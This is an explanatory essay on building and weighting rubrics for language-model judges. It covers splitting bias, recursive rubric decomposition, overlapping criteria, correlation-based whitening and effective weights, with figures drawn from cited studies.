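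The drift can also happen when people choose every weight by hand. Decision analysts help people compare options, such as sites for a power station, by listing what matters and weighting it. They often arrange the list as a *value tree*, which, much like a rubric tree, divides broad objectives into more specific attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight trees with three objectives, spelled out in three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that derived weights from overall judgments. Weber and colleagues suggest that attributes spelled out in detail are more noticeable and come to mind more easily.

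Researchers now call this the *splitting bias*. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) reviewed the literature in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, and all the splitting experiments they identified had found a difference between split and unsplit weights. Drawing on an experiment about choosing a school, Islam and Biswal report that the extra weight can change the ranking of the options.

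Warning people about the bias helps some of them. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training in a real case of lake and river regulation. Most of the university students avoided the bias, but nearly all the local residents showed it. The total weight the residents gave to a group of attributes grew in proportion to the number of attributes in it. The students' result may be weak evidence about ordinary practice, since Marttunen and colleagues note that some of them treated the task as a calculation exercise in minimising the bias.

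The effect on any one person is less certain than the averages suggest. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights even when individuals behave differently. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing an attribute can raise or lower its weight. They think people's answers mainly reflect the attributes' order of importance, and only partly how much more one matters than another.

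Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, instead based their model on the idea that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. For example, the author of the sales rubric might think rival explanations deserve 25% of the score. After the split, the rubric has seven items, so equal weights would give the four parts of that criterion 57% between them. If the author moves only halfway from there towards 25%, the parts still get 41%.

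In a tree, the error can go the other way, giving items in larger branches too little weight. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 environmental and energy decisions, most of which used hierarchical weighting, where people weight the main objectives and the items within each branch as separate groups. Among the uneven trees, the average item in the smallest branch had more weight than the average item in the largest in 71% of 103 sets of weights. Suppose seven items matter equally, two under objective A and five under objective B. B should then have 2.5 times A's weight. Someone who gives each objective half the weight leaves A's items with 25% each and B's with 10%. Marttunen and colleagues call this the *asymmetry bias*. They caution that nobody can observe people's true preferences, so some of these uneven weights may be what people wanted.

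None of these studies involved rubrics, but rubric authors also assign numbers to a list of desirable qualities, so the same biases could plausibly affect them. An author can set the weight of each broad area before dividing it into criteria, so that an area doesn't get more points just because it has more criteria. The author can then compare single criteria from different areas. If one typing error loses as many points as a missing cause, either the criteria are divided badly or the broad areas have the wrong weights.

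### Whether finer criteria separate good answers from bad

So far, the case for splitting has rested on easier verdicts and partial credit. Dhole and Agichtein tested directly whether detail helps a judge recognise the better of two answers. They took conversations from HealthBench and had judges from the Qwen family of models score a good and a bad answer to each, at four levels of detail:

- no rubric, so that the judge gives a single score;
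- five general criteria, one for each of HealthBench's broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness;
- 37 more detailed criteria that many conversations share;
- the criteria that physicians wrote for the particular conversation.

The criteria specific to the conversation identified the good answer most often. The 37 shared criteria also did better than no rubric. The judges often marked both answers as meeting the coarser criteria, which produced many ties. This may be partly because five yes-or-no criteria of equal weight allow only six totals, and a judge can easily grant a broad criterion such as accuracy to any answer without an obvious mistake.

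The test was easy, however. The good answers came from physicians. For the bad ones, Dhole and Agichtein gave a model the conversation with rubrics from other, randomly chosen conversations and told it to write an answer that followed them. Those rubrics were about different patients, so the answers would tend to fail the criteria for the actual conversation. A harder test would compare two sensible answers, one of which contains a subtle error.

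The experiment is better evidence for making criteria specific than for splitting them finely, because its four levels differ in content as well as fineness. The physicians' criteria contain medical facts about the case, which the general ones lack. A rubric writer could divide "is accurate" into accurate statements, accurate numbers and accurate names, and the judge would still have no information about the right answer.

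### A loop that splits criteria automatically

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, automate the splitting. Their method, *Recursive Rubric Decomposition* (RRD), uses sample responses to decide which criteria are too broad:

1. A language model reads the task and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first rubric.
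2. The judge checks every criterion against the eight samples. If more than two of them meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones.
3. Filters reject a proposal if it largely repeats or contradicts an existing criterion, or if it favours answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those from GPT-4o.
4. The loop continues with the new set and stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

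The rubrics grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20, mostly within three rounds.

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on two benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two responses. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and PPE has 10,200 pairs that people compared on a public website. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right. In the RRD row, all criteria have equal weight.

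| Rubric | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9 | 41.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| Written from the task and samples | 66.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 68.2 |

Rubrics that the model wrote from the task alone did worse than no rubric, and on JudgeBench they did worse than chance. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that distract the judge. Ties could also contribute, because their judge prefers a response only if its total score is strictly higher.

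Letting the rubric writer see sample responses helped more than the loop that split and filtered the criteria afterwards. For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the samples raised accuracy by 23.9 points and the loop by another 3.2. In the other three columns, the samples added between 9.2 and 14.5 points and the loop between 2.3 and 6.5. The loop still matters, because in those three columns the rubrics written from samples did slightly worse than no rubric, while RRD did better.

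The source of the samples matters too. The same loop reached 66.6% on JudgeBench with samples from Gemini alone, but 57.4% with samples from GPT-4o alone, barely above the result without a rubric. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of approaches in another model's responses. Another possibility is that Gemini's samples contained more correct answers and the rubric writer passed them on to the judge. The instructions forbid criteria that answer the question, but they also recommend criteria that contain the answer, such as one naming Ottawa as Canada's capital. For a riddle about how many apples are left today, the first criterion gives the answer, ten.

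The gain from splitting on JudgeBench is also rather fragile. The 3.2-point difference amounts to about eleven of the 350 pairs. When Shen and colleagues varied the number of rejections before the loop stops, accuracy with equal weights was 68.6% at 5, 67.4% at 10, 70.0% at 15 and 66.3% at 20, which is slightly below the 66.8% for unsplit rubrics written from samples. They used 15 in their experiments and compared the settings on JudgeBench itself, so the 70.0% may be slightly too high. Equal weights also give more influence to the topics that the loop splits most. A weighting scheme based on correlations between the criteria raised accuracy to 73.3%.

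Training small models with the rubrics also gave modest gains. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, Qwen3-4B scored 81.3% after training with equally weighted RRD rubrics and 79.2% after training with unsplit rubrics written from samples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.6% and 66.9%. On HealthBench's hard subset, the gains were 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 0.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

### When to stop

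RRD tries to split any criterion that many responses meet because it assumes the criterion is too broad, but such a criterion may just be easy or essential. If three of eight sales reports name the true cause, RRD will try to split that criterion even though nothing is wrong with it. The threshold is also low for a method meant to tell responses apart. A yes-or-no criterion that four of the eight samples meet separates 16 of the 28 possible pairs, while one that two samples meet separates only 12, yet RRD would split the first and keep the second. An author working by hand could use a higher threshold and review criteria that nearly every sample meets. Some of those should stay as they are because a failure, however rare, would be serious.

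Shen and colleagues acknowledge that splitting can go too far and produce criteria that track quirks of the samples. One of their own examples shows how this can happen. A user asks for a sales email about making online shops' websites faster, as short as possible and focused on the money the customer will make. The first rubric has seven criteria, including a 100-word limit and the avoidance of technical jargon. The final one has thirty, including an analogy, a case study, statistical evidence, the steps of the service, the specific technologies behind it, and two separate criteria about search-engine rankings. Only one criterion still concerns brevity, so with equal weights its share of the score falls from 14% to 3%, and an email that met the other 29 could hardly be short.

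The theory behind RRD also gives a reason to stop. Shen and colleagues consider *m* criteria of equal weight. Each favours the better response by an average amount $\mu$, with random error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two criteria have a correlation of $\rho$. The probability that the total picks the wrong response is then at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

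If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the second fraction is *m*, so each new criterion lowers the limit on the error. With a correlation of 0.2, the fraction is 3.2 for seven criteria and 4.2 for twenty, and it stays below 5 for any number of criteria. Going from seven criteria to twenty therefore helps about as much as adding one independent criterion. Even that gain assumes the new criteria are as informative as the old ones, which seems unlikely for the email rubric.

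Fixed limits are cruder but easier to apply. Patel and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 criteria per problem, although the rubrics in their finished benchmark have from 2 to 80, with a median of 6. PaperBench's limit of 15 minutes of checking per requirement suits long technical tasks better than a fixed number of criteria. The decision studies give another reason to keep lists short. Marttunen and colleagues found that over two-thirds of the items had a weight of 5% or less in the trees they examined with more than twenty items, and they ask whether those trees would have worked better without the least important items.

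For most rubrics, it is sensible to stop splitting once every criterion is atomic. Before splitting further, the author can look for two real responses that score the same on the existing criterion but would score differently on the proposed parts, and check whether the one that would score higher is actually better. If a reasonable sample contains no such pair, the split probably adds grading work without providing more information about the responses.

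## Finding and treating criteria that overlap

Splitting a quality into several criteria makes overlap more likely. Criteria are *correlated* if their verdicts tend to rise and fall together across responses, and *redundant* if they give credit for the same property of a response. Many correlated criteria aren't redundant, so deleting one of two criteria isn't always right, even when they get the same verdict on almost every response.

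### Why verdicts rise and fall together

The simplest cause of overlap is redundancy. If a sales rubric contains both "names the true cause" and "identifies why sales fell", every report that finds the cause earns two points for the same finding. HealthBench's haemophilia rubric comes close to this, since a single instruction to call for help changes the score by 20 points.

Responses that are good in one way tend to be good in others. An analyst careful enough to find out why sales fell has probably considered other explanations too, so the verdicts on those two criteria will often match. But finding the cause and considering alternatives are both useful, so it makes sense to give credit for each.

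The judge can also make criteria correlate by letting one impression influence several verdicts (the halo effect). This is a grading error, not double counting. Deleting one of the criteria wouldn't correct it, because the impression would still affect the others.

Only redundancy is clearly double counting, and some cases of it are debatable. In the sales rubric, the second criterion builds on the first: one point is for the true cause and another is for the figures that support it. This suits an author who wants the diagnosis to be worth half the points, but not one who meant the rubric to measure four separate qualities.

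### Signs of quality or parts of it

How much the correlation between criteria matters depends on what the total is meant to measure. The problems in an arithmetic test are all signs of the same skill, so pupils who solve one tend to solve the others, and a problem that didn't correlate with the rest would look faulty. Measurement specialists call such criteria *reflective* indicators. The roof, wiring and drains in a building survey are *formative* indicators, which together make up the building's condition and needn't correlate at all. Listing the roof twice distorts the total, but if the drains are left out because they are usually in the same state as the wiring, the survey no longer covers the whole building.

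Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat criteria as signs. They borrow a model from educational testing in which each response has a hidden quality *z*, and the probability that it meets criterion *j* is

$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The criterion's difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting it, and its discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply that chance rises with quality. The method finds the value of $z$ that best fits all the verdicts on a response and uses it as the training reward instead of the point total.

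The model assumes that verdicts are independent once the quality is known, so any correlation between them comes from quality and is a reason to trust the criteria. Criteria that paraphrase each other break this assumption, and the model would then count two verdicts on one property as two pieces of evidence. Yazdani and colleagues restrict the method to rubrics whose criteria share a target, and suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need several targets.

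Most rubrics probably contain both signs and parts. Finding the true cause and presenting it clearly are parts of a good sales report, and neither can stand in for the other. Three criteria that test the diagnosis in different ways would be signs of a single part. Correlation is therefore less worrying within a broad area whose total weight the author has fixed than between areas the author regards as distinct.

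### Checking for overlap

The rubric's author should start by reading the criteria, because this needs no data and is the only way to check what they mean. For each pair, the author asks whether a response could meet A but fail B, and whether one could meet B but fail A. If neither is possible, the criteria are redundant. If only one is possible, one criterion entails the other. If both are possible, the criteria are distinct, no matter how often their verdicts match.

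In RRD, the automatic splitting method described earlier, Shen and colleagues use a language model for this, but their final rubric for the sales email still had two criteria about search-engine rankings.

Calculating correlations can't replace reading the criteria, partly because one criterion can entail another without the two being highly correlated. Suppose 80% of reports name the true cause and 40% also support it with figures. Every report that meets the stricter criterion also meets the looser one, but the correlation between the verdicts is only 0.41. It could reach 1 only if the same share of reports met each criterion.

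The next step is to compute correlations between criteria, starting with several responses to the same task. Pooling tasks can make two criteria correlate even if they are independent within every task. Suppose responses meet each of two such criteria 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones. If half the tasks are easy, the pooled correlation is 0.64. Pooling strong and weak systems can have the same effect, so it helps to compare the correlation within each system with the correlation across all systems.

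Measuring the correlation between two criteria takes many responses. With 48 responses to a task, two unrelated criteria typically show a correlation of about 0.15, positive or negative, by chance. With eight responses, the figure is about 0.38. If a criterion gets the same verdict every time, its correlation with other criteria can't be calculated. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model, got the same verdict on every response in a group of responses to one prompt.

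If two criteria still correlate within tasks, the author can test for a halo effect by editing a response. For example, improving only the layout of a sales report shouldn't change the verdict on its figures. The author can also test for it by giving the two criteria to separate judges, although judges with the same tastes may make the same mistakes.

The last check is *factor analysis*, which looks for a few hidden variables that could account for the correlations between criteria. It is useful when a rubric has many moderately correlated criteria and no pair stands out. It can show that ten criteria behave like two groups, but it can't show whether the groups come from quality, redundancy or the judge.

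### Five criteria on a consulting benchmark

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, report correlations for a rubric that an expert had already checked for overlap. A specialist with more than 15 years in consulting reduced a longer draft to five criteria, with the aim of covering quality without asking graders for overlapping judgments. Three research agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then each completed 70 consulting tasks. Former consultants scored the 210 responses from 0 to 3 on each criterion:

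| | Data integrity | Analytical rigour | Relevance | Execution precision | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | 1 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Analytical rigour | 0.62 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Execution precision | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Format | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1 |

The average correlation is about 0.60. The highest, 0.74, is between data integrity (accurate facts and sources) and execution precision (correct calculations and other operations). Asthana and colleagues point out that calculations based on invented data are bound to be wrong too. Inventing data and miscalculating are distinct faults, but the first often causes the second.

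Asthana and colleagues think the rubric measures two or three underlying factors, but leave a formal factor analysis to future work. Applying principal-components analysis, a simpler relative of factor analysis, to their table gives a first component that accounts for 68% of the variation and a second that accounts for 13%. A common rule of thumb keeps only components that account for more than one criterion's worth of variation, here 20%, which would leave just the first. The second mainly separates data integrity and execution from relevance and format, so there may be a weak distinction between substance and presentation.

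Responses that score zero on every criterion probably inflate the correlations. OpenAI's o3 agent received seven zeros on each criterion, and only seven of its responses had any zeros, so those seven must have scored zero on everything. Asthana and colleagues also count seven technical failures for o3, which may well be the same runs. If a tenth of responses score zero on everything, and the rest have scores that are uncorrelated across criteria, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.8, the correlation between any two criteria is 0.33.

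Differences between the agents seem to matter less. The benchmark also has pass-or-fail checks specific to each task. The rank correlation between a response's average score on the five criteria and the share of checks it passed was 0.75 to 0.77 within each agent and 0.80 across all three. But all of these figures mix easy tasks with hard ones. The halo effect could also have contributed, because one person scored all five criteria for a given response. A second expert reviewed the scores but didn't grade the response from scratch.

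### How many independent criteria a rubric is worth

Correlation limits how much a longer list can reduce chance errors. If *n* criteria have equal weights and equal variances, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, they average out noise as well as this number of independent criteria:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This *effective number* is the fraction in RRD's error limit for equally weighted criteria. Five criteria with a correlation of 0.6 have an effective number of 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Five more with the same correlation would raise it only to about 1.6, and it can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

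The consulting rubric may have more than one and a half useful criteria. The formula requires the correlation between *errors*, but the 0.60 in the consulting data is the correlation between scores, which also reflects real quality. If all of that correlation came from one real quality, the five criteria together would measure it with a reliability of 0.88, by the Spearman–Brown formula. If it all came from the judge's general impression, the average of the five would still have 68% as much noise as a single score. We can't tell from the table of correlations which case is closer to the truth.

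Correlated criteria can also affect decisions separately. Asthana and colleagues accept a response if it averages at least 2.5 on the five criteria, has no zeros and passes at least 80% of its task's checks. Twelve of the rejected responses passed enough checks but scored below 2 on exactly one criterion. That criterion was execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. Some of these responses might have been rejected even with a higher score on that criterion, since scores of 2 on the other four would not be enough for an average of 2.5.

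Neither analytical rigour nor relevance was ever the only low score. Asthana and colleagues still conclude that every criterion contributes, because scores on these two correlate with acceptance (0.47 and 0.34). This is weaker evidence than being the only low score, because a redundant criterion would correlate with acceptance too.

### When the judge merges the criteria

Language-model judges can produce much higher correlations between criteria than the human graders in the consulting study did. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark built from 500 difficult questions that users had put to chatbots. Four model judges compared each answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. They were instructed not to mix the criteria.

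The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. Factor analysis also found little separation, with criteria strongly related to factors other than their own. Correlations this high seem unlikely to arise just because good answers tend to be good in several ways, since some of these qualities compete (a more complete answer is usually less concise).

The judges scored all the criteria in a single request. Feuer and colleagues also had them score one criterion at a time, which changed the raw scores considerably but left the ranking of the models the same. The researchers take this as evidence that joint scoring doesn't cause the overlap between criteria. This is inconclusive, because the ranking could stay the same even if separate scoring made the criteria easier to tell apart.

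Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the five criterion scores predicted each judge's overall verdict, allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The scores left 26.2% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode and 70.8% with it. Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate, because the instructions asked judges to consider how to weight each criterion for the kind of question, and a single set of weights can't reproduce that. Still, 90% is hard to explain this way. A formula that totals the criterion scores avoids this problem, but it can't recover distinctions that the judge failed to make. All four judges are now old, and newer ones may separate criteria better.

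### How much a shared quality explains

Yazdani and colleagues come closest to separating redundancy from the other causes. They took 48 responses to each prompt and fitted their model to each prompt separately, so differences in task difficulty can't create the correlation. They then compared the dependence between verdicts with the dependence that the fitted quality would produce.

The fitted quality explained between 72.8% and 85.3% of the *mutual information* between pairs of verdicts, which measures how much one verdict reveals about the other. The rest was examined by estimating each response's quality without the two criteria in question and checking whether the verdicts on those two still moved together. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the share with leftover redundancy was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above the chance rate. Among the least similar pairs, it was within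 0.7 points of that rate.

Most of the dependence within a task seems to come from something that all the criteria share, and the signs of double counting are concentrated in pairs with similar wording. An author with a long rubric can therefore start with the most similarly worded pairs instead of reading every pair. But the fitted "quality" is only whatever best explains the verdicts together. If a judge's taste for confident prose affected every criterion, it would be part of that quality, so the result doesn't rule out a halo effect.

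A shared quality can explain most of the dependence between criteria even when that dependence is weak. Yazdani and colleagues also split each rubric's criteria at random into two halves and ranked the same responses by the points from each half. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.12 to 0.27 across four datasets. They counted tau as zero when one half gave every response in a group the same points, which lowered these figures somewhat. Within a single task, these criteria are fairly weak signs of a common quality, so adding more of them can still be worthwhile.

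### Merging, dropping and capping

Merging works well for criteria that mean the same thing. The two items about search-engine rankings in the email rubric could become one, weighted by the topic's importance rather than by the sum of the old weights. Merging criteria that only correlate would put separate requirements back into one item, so the criteria would no longer be atomic.

Dropping a criterion is safe if another covers it completely, but risky if the only evidence of overlap is a correlation, because a system can fail one criterion without failing the other. On the consulting benchmark, data integrity and analytical rigour have a correlation of 0.62, yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on data integrity 22 times and on analytical rigour only 8 times. Without the data integrity criterion, the rubric would have hidden that agent's most common serious fault. The risk is greater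 when the rubric is used for training, because training no longer rewards the behaviour that the dropped criterion measured, even if that behaviour used to accompany high scores.

A cap lets several criteria earn points but limits their total. With a cap of *C*, a group contributes

$$\min\Big(C,\ \sum_{k\in\text{group}} w_k v_k\Big)$$

and the denominator of the score includes *C* instead of the group's full points. Suppose the four items about other explanations in the sales rubric keep one point each, but the author caps the group at one point. Reports A and B then keep their original scores. A report that meets the other three criteria and mentions one rival explanation scores 4/4, instead of the 3.25/4 it gets when the four items share the point equally.

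A cap is appropriate if the items are different ways of showing the same thing, so that one or two are enough. Dividing the weight is better if each item adds something. Both approaches keep the group's total weight at the value the author chose, and neither needs data on correlations.

### Reweighting by correlation

Reweighting keeps every criterion but gives correlated ones less weight. Shen and colleagues derive their weights from a more general form of RRD's error limit, in which each criterion *k* has its own weight and its own average lean towards the better response, $\mu_k$, called its *edge*. Let *w* be the list of weights, $\mu$ the list of edges and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the noise, a table of how much the errors of each pair of criteria vary together. If the noise is the same whichever response is better, then

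$$\Pr(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma\,w}\right)$$

The numerator grows with the total push towards the better response, and the denominator grows with the noise in the total. Correlated errors increase the denominator because they don't cancel out. Weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ minimize the limit, but finding the edges $\mu$ requires examples in which the better response is already known.

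Shen and colleagues therefore use $w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. This method, called *whitening*, transforms the criteria into uncorrelated combinations with equal variance, weights these equally, and converts the result into weights for the original criteria. They prove that these weights are the best in the worst case, provided the edges *after* the transformation are non-negative, have a fixed overall size and could be distributed in any way among the combinations. If the original criteria all have the same edge instead, the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$.

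An example with three criteria of equal edges and variances shows the difference. Two of the criteria have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. Whitening gives each correlated criterion a weight of $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.8}$, or 0.745, and the independent criterion a weight of 1. Using $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ lowers the weight of each correlated criterion to $1/(1 + 0.8)$, or 0.556, and leaves the independent criterion at 1.

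| Weights | Each of the pair | Independent criterion | Pair's share | Equivalent number of independent criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 67% | 1.96 |
| $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$ | 0.745 | 1 | 60% | 2.07 |
| $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ | 0.556 | 1 | 53% | 2.11 |

Whitening corrects only part of the double counting. As the pair's correlation approaches 1 and the two criteria become duplicates, their combined share of the weight falls to 59% under whitening and 50% under $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$. Either scheme improves accuracy only slightly in this case (last column).

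The stronger correction, $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, can give a sensible criterion a negative weight, so that meeting it lowers the score. Suppose one criterion has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two others, which have a correlation of 0.1 with each other. The stronger correction then gives weights of −2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. Whitening gives about 0.08, 1.12 and 1.12, which nearly removes the first criterion but doesn't turn it into a penalty.

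The theory and the method use different covariances. In the error limit, $\Sigma$ describes the noise that remains once the better response is known. Shen and colleagues compute the weights from the covariance of scores on responses that aren't labeled as better or worse, and those scores also vary together when the criteria are right. Suppose two criteria each pick the better response 80% of the time and a third does so 55% of the time, all with independent errors. The two good criteria have a correlation of 0.36 because both are usually right. Whitening all three criteria's votes without labels gives the poor criterion 36% of the weight and each good one 32%.

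Estimating the matrix also takes many responses. A rubric of twenty criteria needs more than twenty responses to the same task before $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ exists without adjustments, so the eight samples that RRD uses to write a rubric would be too few on their own. The estimate can change depending on which responses are used, as o3's complete failures on the consulting benchmark suggest.

Correlation-based weights also do not reflect how important each criterion is. Asthana and colleagues did not try any, but if the five consulting criteria are equally variable, whitening would give format about 22% of the weight and execution precision about 18%. With $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, the figures would be 27% and 11%. Execution precision would lose weight because it correlates most with the other criteria, even though it was most often the only criterion with a low score in rejected responses. This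 may be acceptable if the criteria are signs of one quality, but if they are parts of a good report, it makes little sense to give correct calculations less weight than layout because of a correlation.

### Results with three sets of weights

Shen and colleagues compared equal weights, weights that a language model assigned and whitened weights on the same RRD rubrics. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the right response:

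| Weights | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| Assigned by a model | 72.4 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| Whitened | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

Whitening did best in every column. But asking a model to weight the criteria by importance, without using correlations, achieved more than half of the same gain over equal weights. Whitening added another 0.9 to 1.3 points. On JudgeBench with GPT-4o, that difference is about three of the 350 pairs. The PPE results are more reliable because PPE has 10,200 pairs.

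Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, because unequal weights rarely give two responses the same total. Comparing the results with those from slightly varied random weights would show how much of the gain comes from this.

Better evidence that correlation plays a role comes from changing the number of rejected proposals after which RRD stops splitting. With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, accuracy was:

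| Weights | 5 rejections | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 68.6 | 67.4 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| Assigned by a model | 69.7 | 69.1 | 72.4 | 67.1 |
| Whitened | 71.4 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 73.1 |

Between 15 and 20 rejections, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with equal weights, 5.3 with model-assigned weights and only 0.2 with whitened weights. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the longer search adding correlated criteria, which whitening keeps from dominating the total. The results fit this explanation, but all twelve figures come from the same 350 pairs, and the scores with equal weights rise and fall without a clear trend.

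The weighting methods ranked slightly differently when Shen and colleagues used the rubrics to train models. On BiGGen Bench, Qwen3-4B scored 82.8% with whitened weights, 81.3% with equal weights and 80.6% with model-assigned weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 71.1%, 68.6% and 68.0%. Whitening therefore looks useful for long, automatically generated rubrics, where nobody has checked the overlaps by hand and there are enough responses to estimate them. For a human-written rubric of ten or fifteen criteria, merging paraphrases and fixing the weight of each group is simpler, and the author can explain the resulting weights.

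## Setting the weights

After merging or capping overlapping criteria, the rubric's author assigns points to each remaining criterion. These points can determine which response wins, but in many rubrics quite different points produce nearly the same ranking. The ranking also depends on how the verdicts vary across responses.

### Nominal and effective weight

A criterion's *nominal weight* is its stated points, which a response loses by failing it. Its *effective weight* is the share of the variation in total scores that it produces. A criterion that every response meets has no effective weight, whatever its points, because it adds the same amount to every total.

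To calculate effective weights, let *S* be the plain weighted sum of the verdicts, $\sum_k w_k v_k$, without dividing by the maximum. The variance of *S* is its covariance with itself, and since *S* is a sum, that covariance splits into one part per criterion. The effective weight of criterion *k* is its part as a share of the whole:

$$\frac{w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_k,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

The criteria's effective weights add up to 1. If the verdicts are independent, the numerator is $w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the share of responses that meet criterion $k$.

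Suppose a rubric has two independent criteria. The first is worth 8 points, and 95% of responses meet it, so it contributes 64 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 3.04 to the variance of the total score. The second is worth 4 points, and 50% of responses meet it, so it contributes 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.00. The second criterion has a third of the points but produces 57% of the variance.

This isn't necessarily a fault. To give the 8-point criterion two-thirds of the variance, the author would have to raise it to about 13 points, and the rare response that failed it would then lose that many. If 8 points is the right deduction for that failure, the weight should stay at 8. Effective weights show which criteria decide the current ranking, but they are a poor basis for choosing how many points each criterion is worth.

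They also depend on which responses the author grades. The 8-point criterion would contribute 15.36 to the variance, or 79% of the total, if a weaker set of models met it only 60% of the time. As models improve, the criteria that most of them meet lose influence, even if the rubric stays the same.

Correlations can even make an effective weight negative. Suppose three criteria carry one point each, and half the responses meet each of them. Two reward thoroughness and correlate at 0.6 with each other. The third rewards brevity and correlates at −0.6 with both. Each thoroughness criterion then has an effective weight of 56%, and brevity has −11%. Brief responses have lower totals on average, even though brevity carries a third of the points.

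### Why the exact numbers often matter little

Psychologists faced this problem when they combined test scores and ratings to select students or diagnose patients. If there are enough variables, all positively correlated and all scored so that higher is better, almost any set of positive weights gives nearly the same prediction. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, traces this central result to Wilks's *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938).

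Two totals built from the same variables share most of their content, even when their weights differ. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives a two-variable example. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the totals *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80, although their weights are reversed. If *X* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.95.

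Dawes also compared how well several sets of weights predicted real outcomes. The table shows the correlation between each set's predictions and the outcomes. Inferred weights come from a model of how people made their own predictions. Random weights have random sizes but the correct signs. Fitted weights are the ones that best fit one set of cases, tested on other cases.

| Outcome | People's own predictions | Inferred weights | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
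|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted the grades and the faculty ratings better than fitted weights did. Fitted weights predicted better only for the diagnosis, probably because there were 861 patients and just 11 test scores, compared with 90 students and 10 variables for the grades. Dawes reports that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 cases per variable before they predict new cases better than equal weights.

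Dawes was predicting an outcome he could check, and his variables were signs of that outcome. A rubric author often wants the total to measure how good a report is, with each criterion as a part of that quality. In that case, no later outcome can show that the weights were right.

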